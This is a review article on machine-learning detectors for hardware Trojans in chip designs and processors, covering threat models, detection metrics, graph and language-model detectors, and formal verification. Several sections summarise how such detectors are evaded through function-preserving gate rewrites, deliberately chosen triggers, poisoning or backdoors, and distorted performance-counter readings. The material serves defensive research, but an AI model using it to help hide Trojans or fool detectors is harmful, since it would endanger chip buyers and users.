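# Reliability and certification of machine-learning detectors for hardware threats under adversarial evasion

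## What learned hardware security detectors examine and how they can fail

Learned hardware security detectors are machine-learning programs that search chip designs, finished chips and running processors for signs of tampering or attack. Their best-known target is the hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive during ordinary testing and causes harm later. The detectors are called "learned" because engineers fit their decision rules to examples, usually circuits or measurements labeled clean or malicious, whereas older tools use rules that experts wrote by hand.

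Early detection matters because no patch can remove a Trojan from silicon, so the owner has to replace the chip, as Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) point out in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*. Searching a modern design by hand is impractical because large circuits have millions of nets, the wires that connect logic gates, according to Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues (2022) in *R-HTDetector*.

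### From purchased blocks to a working chip

Few companies design every part of a chip themselves. A design house buys ready-made blocks, such as a serial port or a memory controller, from outside vendors. These blocks are called intellectual property (IP) cores. Engineers combine them with their own work in source code that describes the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL). Synthesis software turns the RTL code into a netlist, which lists the circuit's gates and the connections between them, called nets. The gates come from a library of standard cells. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires to produce a layout, a geometric drawing of the transistors and connections. A factory, called a foundry, makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the circuit in silicon. The chip is then packaged, tested, loaded with keys and other data, and assembled onto a circuit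 board, where it is used for years.

*Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) explains that most design houses send fabrication to outside foundries because a state-of-the-art factory costs too much to build. A dishonest vendor can add gates to a block before selling it, and a dishonest foundry can alter the layout or the masks. During chip development, between those two stages, a rogue employee or a compromised design tool can change the RTL or the netlist. The lecture slides *Hardware Trojan* (Tehranipoor, 2021) simplify this to three parties (vendor, chip developer and foundry) and list seven attack models, one for every combination in which at least one party is untrustworthy. The buyer of an off-the-shelf chip faces the worst of the seven because they can't vouch for any of the three parties.

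Newer papers consider attackers at more points in the supply chain. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), the attacker supplies the standard-cell library and hides the Trojan inside a cell, while the design house's own RTL stays clean. A netlist built from that library would still list ordinary cells, so a detector that reads only the names and wiring of gates would find nothing unusual. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the layout files on their way to the foundry.

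Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rank the designer as more dangerous than the integrator or the manufacturer. They rate the severity of collusion among all three at 10, which drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the threats and don't measure how far apart they are. Rekhi and colleagues reason that a designer knows which internal conditions almost never arise, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to notice. The point about manufacturers is weaker than it looks, because a foundry can also replace or alter existing cells, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes.

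Rekhi and colleagues also hold that nobody can add a Trojan circuit to a chip after packaging. That is reasonable for the silicon itself but does not extend to whole devices. *SenTrojan* (2026), which deals with sensors, includes attackers in assembly or maintenance who swap components, add small circuits or alter the tracks on the board.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. In Tehranipoor's example, the trigger's output switches on only when wire *a* carries 0 and wires *b* and *c* carry 1. Suppose the payload then inverts a fourth signal, *S*. For the other seven of the eight possible combinations, *S* is correct and the chip behaves as designed.

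A tester would quickly trigger a three-wire condition by chance, so attackers build triggers from several nets that rarely take the required value. If four independent conditions each hold one time in a hundred, all four hold together once in a hundred million. Whitten and colleagues put the odds of triggering many Trojans at one in 2 to the power 64, and trying that many combinations at a hundred million a second would take about 5,800 years. In their example, the trigger controls a multiplexer, a switch that selects between two signals, and sends secret data to an output pin, which is more useful to an attacker than inverting a wire. Other payloads disable the chip or wear it out early. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, note that the trigger and payload can be as small as one gate each.

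Ordinary verification is a poor defence against Trojans because it checks that a design does what its specification lists, and a Trojan adds something extra. Comparing the design with a golden model, a trusted copy free of Trojans, would expose the addition, but the buyer of an IP core usually has only the vendor's code and a description of what it is supposed to do.

### What the detectors take as input

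One family of detectors reads design files before the chip is made. These detectors take RTL or a netlist and assign a suspicion score to each gate, each net or the whole circuit. Many describe a gate by a row of numbers, such as how many gates feed it within a few steps or how far it is from the nearest flip-flop, a one-bit memory element. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use 36 such numbers in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*. A graph neural network instead builds its own description by repeatedly combining each gate's data with its neighbours'. The approach works because a Trojan's trigger needs an unusual arrangement of logic to test for a complicated condition. However, buyers of finished chips rarely have the netlist, and a clean netlist is no evidence about what a foundry did afterwards.

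Detectors for finished chips use physical measurements. Laboratories can image a chip's layers with X-rays or an electron microscope and compare them with the layout. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives strong evidence but takes days to weeks per device and often destroys it. Electrical measurements are quicker. A Trojan's extra gates leak a little current, draw more when they switch and slow the paths they touch, and some of these effects appear even when the trigger condition is only partly met. Tehranipoor defines sensitivity as the extra current divided by the current of the untampered circuit, so a small Trojan in a large chip produces only a weak signal. Untampered chips from the same production line also vary, sometimes by more than the Trojan's effect.

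Most of these methods need a golden chip for comparison. In one variant, Thummala and colleagues train a model on the power consumption of clean microcontrollers alone and flag any device that deviates. They intend it as a screening step, cheaper than imaging and stronger than a functional test, to select devices for closer inspection.

The remaining kind of detector monitors a processor while it runs. Processors contain hardware performance counters, registers that chip makers added for debugging and that count events such as completed instructions, cache misses and wrongly predicted branches. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* describes Intel processors that offer hundreds of countable events but only three fixed and four programmable counters per core, so a detector can use only a handful of counts at a time. Detectors mostly use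 these counts to find malicious programs, but the counts can also reveal a Trojan that has become active. One method surveyed in *Application of Machine Learning in Hardware Trojan Detection* classifies cache-miss rates to find Trojans in processor cores, and another reads the data traffic between cores.

### Side channels as a tool and as a threat

Power draw, electromagnetic emission and timing are side channels, by-products of a computation that let an outsider infer what happened inside it. The term is used for both attacks and defences in hardware security, which causes much confusion.

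A side-channel attack extracts secrets from the by-products of computation, such as power consumption. An attacker can record the power a chip uses while it encrypts data and work out the secret key from small differences between the traces. The chip need not contain a Trojan or any other modification. Some attacks don't need measuring instruments either, because two programs on one processor share its cache, the small fast memory next to the core, and one program can learn about the other from how the cache behaves. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examine detectors that use performance counters to try to catch such attacks.

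Side-channel detection uses the same kind of recording as a side-channel attack, but for defense. An inspector measures a chip's power or emissions to check that it contains only the expected circuit or runs only the expected software, rather than to extract its secrets. The two uses also happen at different stages of a chip's life. Rekhi and colleagues place side-channel attacks mainly in the period when a chip is in use, and Trojan insertion in design and manufacture.

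### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector normally outputs a score between 0 and 1, and its operator picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of Trojan items the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Neither rate reflects how many Trojan and clean items there are, and in this field the two numbers differ enormously.

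A hypothetical chip has a million gates, 100 of which belong to a Trojan, and is checked by a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan gates | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean gates | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A clean chip of the same size would produce about 10,000 flags, so the number of flags barely distinguishes the infected chip from a clean one. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean gate in 11,000. An engineer needs only one of the 90 hits to expose the Trojan, but still has to inspect the flags to find it. If the Trojan's gates sit close together, the flags around them may form a visible cluster.

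Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low when either precision or recall is low, and for the invented chip it is 0.018 despite the 90% recall. Plain accuracy, the share of items classified correctly, is nearly useless at these proportions, since a detector that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate.

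Unlike F1, average precision does not depend on the threshold. It is the mean of the precision values at each genuine Trojan item when all items are ranked from most to least suspicious. If the data contains three Trojan gates, ranked first, third and tenth, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/10, and the average precision is about 0.66. A random ranking would score roughly the share of Trojan items in the data.

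Real results show the same trade-off between catching Trojans and avoiding false alarms. Xiao and colleagues assembled 16 netlists from Trust-Hub, the public collection that researchers use to test most Trojan detectors, with 340 Trojan gates among 49,124. In the easiest of their three tests, logistic regression caught 94% of Trojan gates but flagged 8.7% of clean ones, for an F1 of 0.286. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught only 85% of Trojan gates but had an F1 of 0.914 because it flagged 0.06% of clean ones.

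Whitten and colleagues tested on data with about 157 clean gates for each Trojan gate. Their best detector by F1 reached 48% precision at 69% recall, catching 50 of 72 Trojan gates with 54 false alarms. They calculate that about 95% of one older detector's flags were false. Even the improved precision depends heavily on the benchmark's ratio of clean to Trojan gates. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision on the invented chip, with one Trojan gate in 10,000, would drop to about 1.4%. Scores for whole circuits need separate handling because they also depend on the benchmark's proportions. Whitten and colleagues cite a detector that tells infected circuits from clean ones with 98.95% accuracy, but roughly half of the circuits in such data are infected, and the engineer must still find the Trojan after a correct answer.

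### Four ways to fail

A detector can fail without any attempt at evasion when a design differs from those in its training data. The model has learned what clean and malicious gates look like in a few circuits, and those patterns do not hold in the new one. When Xiao and colleagues removed every version of a circuit from the training data before testing on it, the random forest's F1 fell from 0.914 to 0.460. The problem is worse when the new design is much larger. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, found that representative graph-learning models failed to detect the Trojans in new test cases built on much larger netlists.

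In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained detector so that the detector passes it. The changed input must still carry out the attack. An image can tolerate a little random noise, but a careless edit can break a circuit, so Hasegawa and colleagues study an attacker who replaces gates with others that compute the same function. This changes the numbers that describe the Trojan's nets without changing how the Trojan behaves. The attacker cannot see inside the model but can repeatedly submit Trojan nets and read the scores, which is a fair assumption if detection becomes a commercial service that vendors can also use. Evasion is also possible on running processors, where Kosasih and colleagues hid a cache attack inside a harmless program and found no statistically significant change in the counter values.

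Poisoning corrupts a detector before it is deployed, whereas evasion works around what it has already learned. The attacker adds chosen examples or false labels to the training data, or tampers with the model before its user receives it. This may make the detector worse in general, or it may add a backdoor, which produces the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears. Liu and colleagues stress that a backdoor leaves normal operation unaffected, so good scores on an ordinary test set don't prove that there isn't one.

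Faulty measurements can make a detector unreliable even when its model and training data are sound. Power readings vary with noise, temperature, age and differences between chips. Some processors overcount certain events, and because the counters do not track which program caused an event, one program's activity ends up in another's record. Das and colleagues found that when a malware sample shared the processor with other software for one minute, the system switched it in or out so often that about 15% of its data was contaminated or incomplete. Recording the counts carefully at each switch raised the F1 score for one malware family from 0.62 to 0.94 with the same type of classifier. For the simpler task of separating malware from harmless programs, the score rose only from 87% to 89%, so the harm depends heavily on what the detector has to distinguish.

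An attacker can also cause bad measurements on purpose. Das and colleagues show that a program can trigger page faults, interruptions that occur when data is not yet in memory, to inflate the instruction count that a defence relies on. Because this attack evades detection by distorting the measurements, retraining the classifier on cleaner data would not stop it.

### Two meanings of certification

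In machine learning, a certificate is a mathematical proof about a model's answers. A robustness certificate proves that no change from a stated set will alter the model's answer on a particular input. For example, it might prove that a model will still flag a particular net no matter how an attacker replaces up to three nearby gates with equivalent ones. The proof does not cover a fourth replacement, and it does not show that the original answer was correct. A model that calls every circuit clean would be certified robust on every input but would never catch a Trojan.

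In product certification, an assessor examines a tool or component against written requirements and issues a statement that buyers can rely on. NIST uses the term in this sense in a report on a semiconductor workshop, where it groups certification with the testing, attestation, verification and validation of components. An assessor may accept a robustness certificate as evidence, but the certificate covers only evasion within its stated limits. The assessor needs tests and records to establish where the training data came from, whether the instruments were accurate and how the detector performs on a customer's unfamiliar design.

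## The case for screening hardware with learned detectors

One reason to use learned detectors is that the buyer of a circuit design usually has no golden model to compare it with. Oya, Shi and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Score-Based Classification Method for Identifying Hardware-Trojans at Gate-Level Netlists* that design work produces only one result, such as a single netlist. Engineers can take a chip apart to look for a Trojan, but Alrahis and colleagues note that this happens only after fabrication, too late to prevent the damage.

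Manual review doesn't scale to large designs, and ordinary tests rarely activate a hardware Trojan's trigger. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a tool that generates test inputs specifically to activate Trojans but still fails on triggers with a probability below one in a million.

### Why fixed rules go out of date

Rule-based software can search a whole design quickly, but attackers can study the rules and design around them. Yasaei and colleagues describe a decade of examples. One of the earliest tools flagged circuitry that stayed unused during verification, so other researchers hid Trojans in logic that is almost unused. FANCI, a later tool, caught those by looking for signals with very little control over the result, but *DeTrust* then presented triggers that FANCI misses. Rules based on a Trojan's purpose also missed some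 Trojans. One rule against leaking secret keys caught a Trojan in an encryption core but missed a similar one. A later rule caught both, but not a Trojan that degrades the chip.

Engineers can update a learned detector by adding examples of a new Trojan to its training data and retraining it. Yasaei and colleagues needed about four minutes to train their RTL model and 73 minutes to train their netlist model. Somebody still has to find or invent the new Trojan first, so learning shortens the delay in updating a detector but doesn't eliminate it.

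A recent contest gives some evidence against the argument. At the ICCAD chip-design conference in 2025, the design-software company Cadence asked entrants to find ten published types of Trojan in 60 netlists they had not seen, and supplied labelled examples to encourage machine learning. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, instead wrote rules by hand, roughly one for each type. Their rules located the Trojan gates in the 40 infected netlists with an average F1 of 0.957, compared with an average of 0.886 for the top five teams. A BERT language model that they trained on the contest's 30 public netlists scored 0.254.

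Hand-written rules can beat learned detectors when the Trojans are few and known. The contest included only ten types of Trojan, and the ten hand-written rules might have missed any other type. Some of the rules also depend on the names of wires in a design, which the vendor controls. The case for learning is strongest when Trojans vary more than an expert can list, which the contest did not test.

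### Describing each net with numbers

The simplest learned detector turns each net into a row of numbers and classifies the row. Hasegawa and colleagues list 51 such numbers, 45 of which are counts of nearby logic-gate inputs, flip-flops, multiplexers, loops and signals fixed at 0 or 1. The software makes each count separately for distances of one to five gates, and on both the input and output sides of the net for everything except logic-gate inputs. The other six numbers are distances to the nearest circuit input, circuit output, flip-flop and multiplexer.

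These counts can reveal a trigger because a trigger has to combine many signals into one. If a net comes out of a four-input gate that is fed by four more four-input gates, it has four inputs one level back and 16 two levels back. A net in ordinary logic built from two-input gates would have two and four. Neither count alone proves that a net belongs to a trigger, since a harmless comparator also combines many signals, but the classifier can use the counts together with the distances.

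Hasegawa, Togawa and colleagues used a random forest to pick the 11 most useful of the 51 numbers. An evaluation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *設計・製造におけるチップの脆弱性検知手法の研究開発* ("Research and development of methods for detecting chip vulnerabilities in design and manufacturing"), describes the neural network that takes these 11 numbers as input. It has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and two outputs, "normal" and "Trojan". During training, the software adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the labels of known nets. The trained network then takes the 11 numbers for a new net and gives the probability that the net belongs to a Trojan.

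The developers reported that the 11-number method found 84.8% of Trojan nets. The ministry reports that it found at least 84% and correctly passed at least 95% of clean nets. That was a good result for an automatic search with no golden model, but a 5% false positive rate would produce about 50,000 false flags on a chip with a million nets.

### Letting each gate learn from its neighbours

A graph neural network (GNN) replaces most of these hand-picked counts with repeated averaging. The detector in Lashen, Alrahis and colleagues (2023), *TrojanSAINT*, updates the description of a gate *u* with this rule:

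new h(u) = σ( [ W × average of h(v) over all neighbours v of u,  B × h(u) ] )

h(u) is the row of numbers that currently describes gate *u*. W and B are tables of weights that training adjusts. The square brackets join two rows end to end, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

In an example circuit with three gates, gate A feeds gate B, which feeds gate C. Each gate starts with a single number, its input count. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the example assumes that applying W, B and σ leaves all numbers unchanged.

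| Gate | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, four inputs | 4 | 2, 4 | 2.5, 2, 2, 4 |
| B, two inputs | 2 | 2.5, 2 | 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2 |
| C, one input | 1 | 2, 1 | 2.5, 2, 2, 1 |

In the first round, B averages its neighbours' numbers, 4 and 1, to get 2.5, and keeps its own 2 beside that average. In the second round, C copies B's row, because B is its only neighbour, so C's description now depends on A although no wire joins them. If A had two inputs instead of four, C's first number would be 1.5. After more rounds, each row reflects gates further away. In a real network, the weights also keep the rows from doubling in length each round.

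However, averaging loses information. Neighbours with the values 4 and 1 give the same average as neighbours with 3 and 2. Alrahis and colleagues note that GNNs can produce identical descriptions for different circuits. GNNs can also fail to recognise that two circuits do the same job with different gates, unless the description includes what the gates compute.

### GNN4TJ gives one verdict for a whole design

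Yasaei and colleagues apply a similar averaging rule to RTL code in their detector, GNN4TJ. Their software merges all the design's files into one and works out which signals and operations each signal depends on. It joins these dependencies into a data-flow graph, whose nodes are signals, constants and operations such as AND or XOR. Each node starts with a tag for its type. Signals with familiar names get their own tags, so "clk" and "clock" are both tagged as the clock.

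The graph then goes through two rounds of neighbour aggregation. A pooling step scores the nodes and keeps the top 80%. The software takes the largest value in each position across the remaining nodes to form a single row for the design, and a small classifier uses that row to label the design infected or clean.

Yasaei and colleagues reported that GNN4TJ caught 97% of infected RTL designs with 92% precision, in about 21 milliseconds per design. Netlists were harder to screen. The graph of an AES encryption core grew from about 13,000 nodes in RTL to 300,000 as a netlist, and recall was 84% even after they trimmed the graphs and built a separate model.

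GNN4TJ used a fairly strict test for its time, excluding every version of a circuit, clean or infected, from training before testing on it. But its dataset had only 132 designs, 85 infected and 47 clean. At that ratio, 92% precision would mean wrongly flagging roughly 15% of the clean designs. Three of the five test circuits were encryption cores, and the paper acknowledges that the model did better on those because they resemble each other. High recall is also easy to achieve. Without the pooling step, the netlist model reached 100% recall on one circuit by calling every version infected. GNN4TJ has since scored much lower in independent retests on other designs.

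### TrojanSAINT labels individual gates

Lashen and colleagues designed TrojanSAINT to locate Trojans by labelling each gate. It turns the netlist into an undirected graph with one node per gate. Each node's initial features are the gate's type, its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections, and its shortest distances to the circuit's inputs and outputs.

Large netlists are hard to train on in one piece, so the software takes random walks through the graph and trains on the small subgraphs it collects. Some gates appear in more walks than others, and the training procedure corrects for this so that those gates don't dominate. Once trained, the model scores every gate in a new netlist.

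The threshold matters a great deal because Trojan gates are so scarce in the training data that the models give them low scores even when they partly recognise them. Lashen and colleagues tried thresholds between 0 and 0.5 on a validation set and kept the one with the highest average of the true positive rate (the share of Trojan gates caught) and the true negative rate (the share of clean gates passed). They also tuned several rival models this way. An ordinary neural network with the same inputs went from catching 6% of Trojan gates to 82%, but the share of clean gates it passed fell from 96% to 74%.

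TrojanSAINT's best-known result is a true positive rate of 98% and a true negative rate of 96%, averaged over 17 Trust-Hub netlists. Lashen and colleagues call this a "best case" because they used the same set for validation and testing, in effect tuning the threshold on the circuit they tested.

When all versions of the test circuit were kept out of training, the graph network's rates fell to 78% and 85%. The threshold was still usually tuned on other infected versions of the same circuit. The true positive rate ranged from 100% on some netlists to 13% on another. A random forest reached 70% and 88%, so the graph network's average of the two rates was only about 2.5 percentage points higher in this harder test.

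### Better graphs and language models

Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021), in *Node-wise Hardware Trojan Detection Based on Graph Learning*, also label individual gates but keep more information about the circuit. Their graph includes the direction of each signal and the probability that each gate outputs 0 or 1. These probabilities help because a trigger's output almost never changes. Because Trojan gates are scarce, they split the clean gates into batches and train on each batch together with all the Trojan gates.

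On 24 Trust-Hub netlists, where 0.2% of the gates belonged to Trojans, the method reached 89% recall and 97.8% precision. A random forest with 36 hand-picked features reached 63.6% recall and 95.7% precision. Each netlist was tested with a detector trained on the other 23, which can include the same circuit with a different Trojan. This makes the test easier than one that excludes every version of the circuit from training.

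They also generated 100 new circuits with random Trojans. The precision of the 36-feature method fell to 74.9%, while one of their graph models had 86.8% recall and 99.3% precision. This is the most direct support for the claim that hand-picked features become outdated faster than learned ones, but it is limited. They trained both methods on 20 circuits from the same generator, so the trained models had already seen similar Trojans, while the people who picked the features had not.

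Language models allow a detector to work on RTL code without building a graph. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model further trained on hardware code to convert the whole design and each of its lines into separate lists of numbers. A second network compresses the lists to 128 numbers, and a set of decision trees makes the final decision. To classify a line, the trees also use the lines around it. This raised the F1 for Trojan lines from 0.81 to 0.88, since a trigger and its payload often sit next to each other.

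For TrojanLoC's dataset, GPT-4.1 inserted four kinds of Trojan into about 4,000 clean designs. Comments and variable names that would give the Trojans away were then removed. TrojanLoC reached an F1 of 0.99 at telling infected designs from clean ones, but about 80% of the designs were infected, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.89. The F1 for clean designs is more informative. It was 0.96 for TrojanLoC and 0.87 for GPT-4o, a general model given only the code and a question. Both results concern Trojans written by one language model, and a human attacker may write different ones.

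### What an imperfect screen is worth

Supporters can claim that an imperfect detector helps reviewers make better use of their limited time and makes an attacker's work harder. However, none of these results would justify accepting a design just because a detector found nothing.

The developers disagree about how far flagging suspicious parts helps reviewers. Yasaei and colleagues criticise older tools that mark suspicious parts because somebody then has to check them all by hand. Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues answer that an engineer who hears only that a design is infected may reasonably doubt it, whereas a list of suspect gates gives them somewhere to start and something to check with other tools. Which side is right depends on the length of the list. A useful measure is how much more common Trojan gates are among the flagged gates than in the whole circuit:

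gain = share of Trojan gates flagged / share of all gates flagged

On a chip with a million gates, 100 of them malicious, TrojanSAINT would flag about 150,000 gates at the rates from its harder test. It would catch 78% of the Trojan gates by flagging 15% of all gates, a gain of about five. The node-wise method's average scores imply about 25 false flags among the roughly 620,000 clean gates in its 24 test netlists. At the same rates, it would flag about 41 clean gates and 89 Trojan gates on this chip, 130 in all, for a gain of nearly 7,000. An engineer could check 130 gates but not 150,000, a much larger practical difference than the one between 78% and 89% recall. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is less useful for ranking the methods than for showing how much a screen's value depends on false alarms.

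Xiao, Wang and colleagues report that true Trojan lines appear in the top 3–5% of TrojanLoC's ranking, which they say cuts manual review more than tenfold. However, their F1 scores for Trojan and clean lines are consistent only if about a quarter of the test lines belonged to Trojans, and those lines can't all be in the top 5%. The 3–5% figure makes more sense if it describes where a reviewer would find the first Trojan lines. The designs also average only about 110 lines, so the top 5% is five or six lines. A real block with a small Trojan among thousands of lines would be a much harder test.

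A detector also needs to clear clean designs, which presumably make up most of what a buyer checks. Nader Tehrani and colleagues report that the top five teams in the 2025 contest cleared only 70% of the Trojan-free netlists on average. Their own hand-written rules cleared 19 of 20, and every team also flagged the one that the rules wrongly flagged. A buyer who gets false alarms on three in ten clean designs may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

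A fair test of the modest claim would give two groups of reviewers the same designs, most of them clean, and the same number of hours, but show the detector's flags to only one group. The comparison would show whether the flags help reviewers find more Trojans and how much time they lose on false alarms. It would also show whether reviewers neglect the parts that the detector did not flag. If they do, a Trojan that evades the detector is more likely to be missed than it would have been without one. The detector papers report benchmark scores, which don't measure how the flags affect reviewers.

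The argument that screening makes attacks harder needs different evidence. A screened Trojan must get a low score from the detector as well as pass ordinary tests, which might take extra engineering time, extra gates that are easier to notice, or a weaker payload. The history of fixed rules suggests that attackers can adapt each time, so the argument depends on how difficult adapting is. Researchers would have to measure the hours, failed attempts and added circuitry that a skilled attacker needs, including one who can try out designs on the same detector beforehand.

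Few industrial uses are documented. In December 2020, Toshiba Information Systems launched HTfinder, a checking service based partly on the Japanese research behind the 11-number detector. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the company still offered the service at the end of November 2025 and carries out a few inspections a year. The ministry does not report how many Trojans the inspections found or how many false alarms they raised, and a few inspections a year would be too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

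Researchers on a follow-up project interviewed 15 semiconductor companies in Japan and abroad in fiscal 2022. They found a need for security assurance, but chip and design vendors were reluctant to adopt it because it would raise their costs. Some of these vendors said they would comply if it were required, for example by government procurement rules.

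## The case against relying on learned detectors alone

Some critics of learned detectors would accept a "clean" verdict only from a detector that has withstood deliberate attempts to fool it or has a mathematical guarantee. Others prefer checks that don't learn from examples, such as formal proofs and microscope images. Both groups object to a buyer accepting a design just because a trained model found nothing in it, but neither rules out using a model to choose where reviewers look first.

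### Tests on Trojans that nobody aimed at the detector

Developers usually score a tool by counting how many Trojans it catches in a fixed set. In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue that these scores create a "false sense of security" when the set consists of randomly placed Trojans. They examined eight published techniques for finding Trojans in fabricated chips. Developers tested all eight on Trojans built by sampling at random from a circuit's rare nets, which almost always carry the same value. Five of the eight had a reported success rate, ranging from 79% to 97%.

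An attacker in a foundry doesn't have to choose a trigger at random. Suppose a circuit offers 10,000 possible triggers and a set of tests activates 9,500 of them. The tests score 95% against random triggers, but an attacker needs only one of the other 500. The score measures how many triggers the tests miss, but not how hard those triggers are to find. *ATTRITION* examines that difficulty with a program that learns to choose triggers deliberately, and the program evaded all eight techniques.

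None of those techniques is a learned netlist detector, so the argument applies to such detectors only indirectly, through Trust-Hub. *ATTRITION* describes Trust-Hub's Trojans as built from randomly selected rare nets and last updated in 2017, while Popryho and colleagues call the public benchmarks hand-crafted. On either account, nobody designed these Trojans to evade today's detectors.

Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttackGNN* that developers of graph neural network detectors had not thoroughly tested them on inputs built to mislead them, even though the detectors had earned high scores. This is a serious omission in a security tool because a dishonest vendor can keep rewriting an infected block until it passes. *AttackGNN* reports rewrites that defeated the detector TrojanSAINT on every infected circuit tried. Ganji, Amir and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning-based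 Adversary Modeling for Hardware Systems*, found a similar mistake elsewhere in hardware security, where some protections looked safe only because of inaccurate assumptions about the attacker.

It is harder to say what would count as passing, because a detector that survives one attack may fail against the next. A guarantee would settle more, but *AttackGNN* notes that existing certificates cover small changes to a graph's nodes and edges, while rewriting a circuit can change the whole graph. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input, and worry that users who believe they have a guarantee will skip other safeguards. Buyers therefore have good reason to discount a "clean" verdict, but they don't yet have a clear standard for accepting one.

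### Comparing a circuit with a trusted version

The argument for using checks that don't rely on learning is that a model trained on examples can always miss something new. In *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) accept that machine learning handles large designs well but call it "inherently not exhaustive". A formal proof can cover every possible input, so a rare trigger doesn't help hide a Trojan from it.

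The most direct example is equivalence checking, which *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) describes. Software gives a trusted circuit and a suspect circuit the same inputs and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate, which produces 1 when they differ. An OR gate combines the results, so its output is 1 if any pair differs. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, searches for an input that makes the OR gate produce 1. If no such input exists, the circuits compute the same function.

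The search can take a long time. For circuits without memory, equivalence checking is coNP-complete, so no method runs in polynomial time on every pair of circuits unless P equals NP. This worst-case result does not prove that the hardest cases need exponential time, and it is a poor guide to how long checking a particular chip will take. Memory adds to the difficulty, and Popryho and colleagues list the growing number of states among the reasons that proofs are resource-intensive on industrial designs.

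Popryho and colleagues inserted Trojan-like circuits into large netlists and used equivalence checking to confirm that normal behaviour had not changed. The functional checks took under three minutes on a design with 2.2 million connections because the software examined only the edited region. A buyer looking for an unknown Trojan doesn't know where to look and can't narrow the search this way. The edited circuits also passed because the researchers deliberately held each trigger inactive during the check, and an equivalence proof covers only the conditions under which the engineer runs it.

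Most buyers of IP cores can't use this check because they have no golden model. A design house can compare a netlist with its own RTL and catch a Trojan that a compromised synthesis tool added. But if a vendor's RTL already contains the Trojan, a successful proof only shows that the netlist contains it too.

### Comparing a circuit with itself

Duque Antón and colleagues found a way to check some designs without a reference. Their software models two copies of the same circuit and gives both the same inputs, but lets the solver choose a different starting state for each. A starting state can represent any history, including one that has already activated a Trojan. If the Trojan is active in one copy and dormant in the other, the copies behave differently, and the solver produces an example that points to the payload.

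The method suits accelerators whose answer to one input doesn't depend on the inputs before or after it. An encryption core usually works this way, but a processor doesn't, because its correct results depend on what earlier instructions stored. Duque Antón and colleagues tested 28 infected encryption designs from Trust-Hub and detected every Trojan. Failed proofs exposed 27, and a search for signals the proofs didn't cover exposed the other. Each proof took one to three seconds. The clean AES designs raised no false alarms, while the clean RSA designs raised two, which an engineer had to examine and dismiss.

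These results weaken the claim that formal checks always need a golden model, but only for a narrow class of designs and Trojans. A trigger that depends only on the current input would fire in both copies at once, so the copies would still agree. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three designs with such triggers. They also tested a different kind of circuit, a serial port, and found its Trojan after three false alarms.

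### Following secrets through a circuit

Information-flow verification doesn't need a trusted copy either. An engineer names an asset, such as an encryption key, and checks whether it can reach a part of the circuit that should not receive it. The engineer can also check whether an unauthorised part can change a protected value, such as the address of a processor's next instruction.

*Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) adapts software that normally generates tests for manufacturing faults. The method treats one bit of the key as if it were faulty and uses the software to find which registers the fault could affect. In an encryption core, the key should influence only the logic that leads to the encrypted output, so a register that receives key information but doesn't feed that output is suspicious. Some Trojans instead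 leak the key through the legitimate output. The method looks for these by searching for unusually short paths from the key to the output, because the normal encryption logic is much deeper.

Nahiyan and colleagues' method detected all 18 Trojans in their study. In one AES core, it found 42 places that could observe a key bit, 16 of them malicious, in about four minutes. However, they selected Trojans that leak secrets or tamper with protected values, which are the violations their method looks for. A Trojan that only drains a battery need not do either. Engineers must also specify the assets and their legitimate paths in advance, which is harder for a processor than for an encryption key. Popryho and colleagues add that when a formal check fails, the engineer may have a large region of logic to search by hand.

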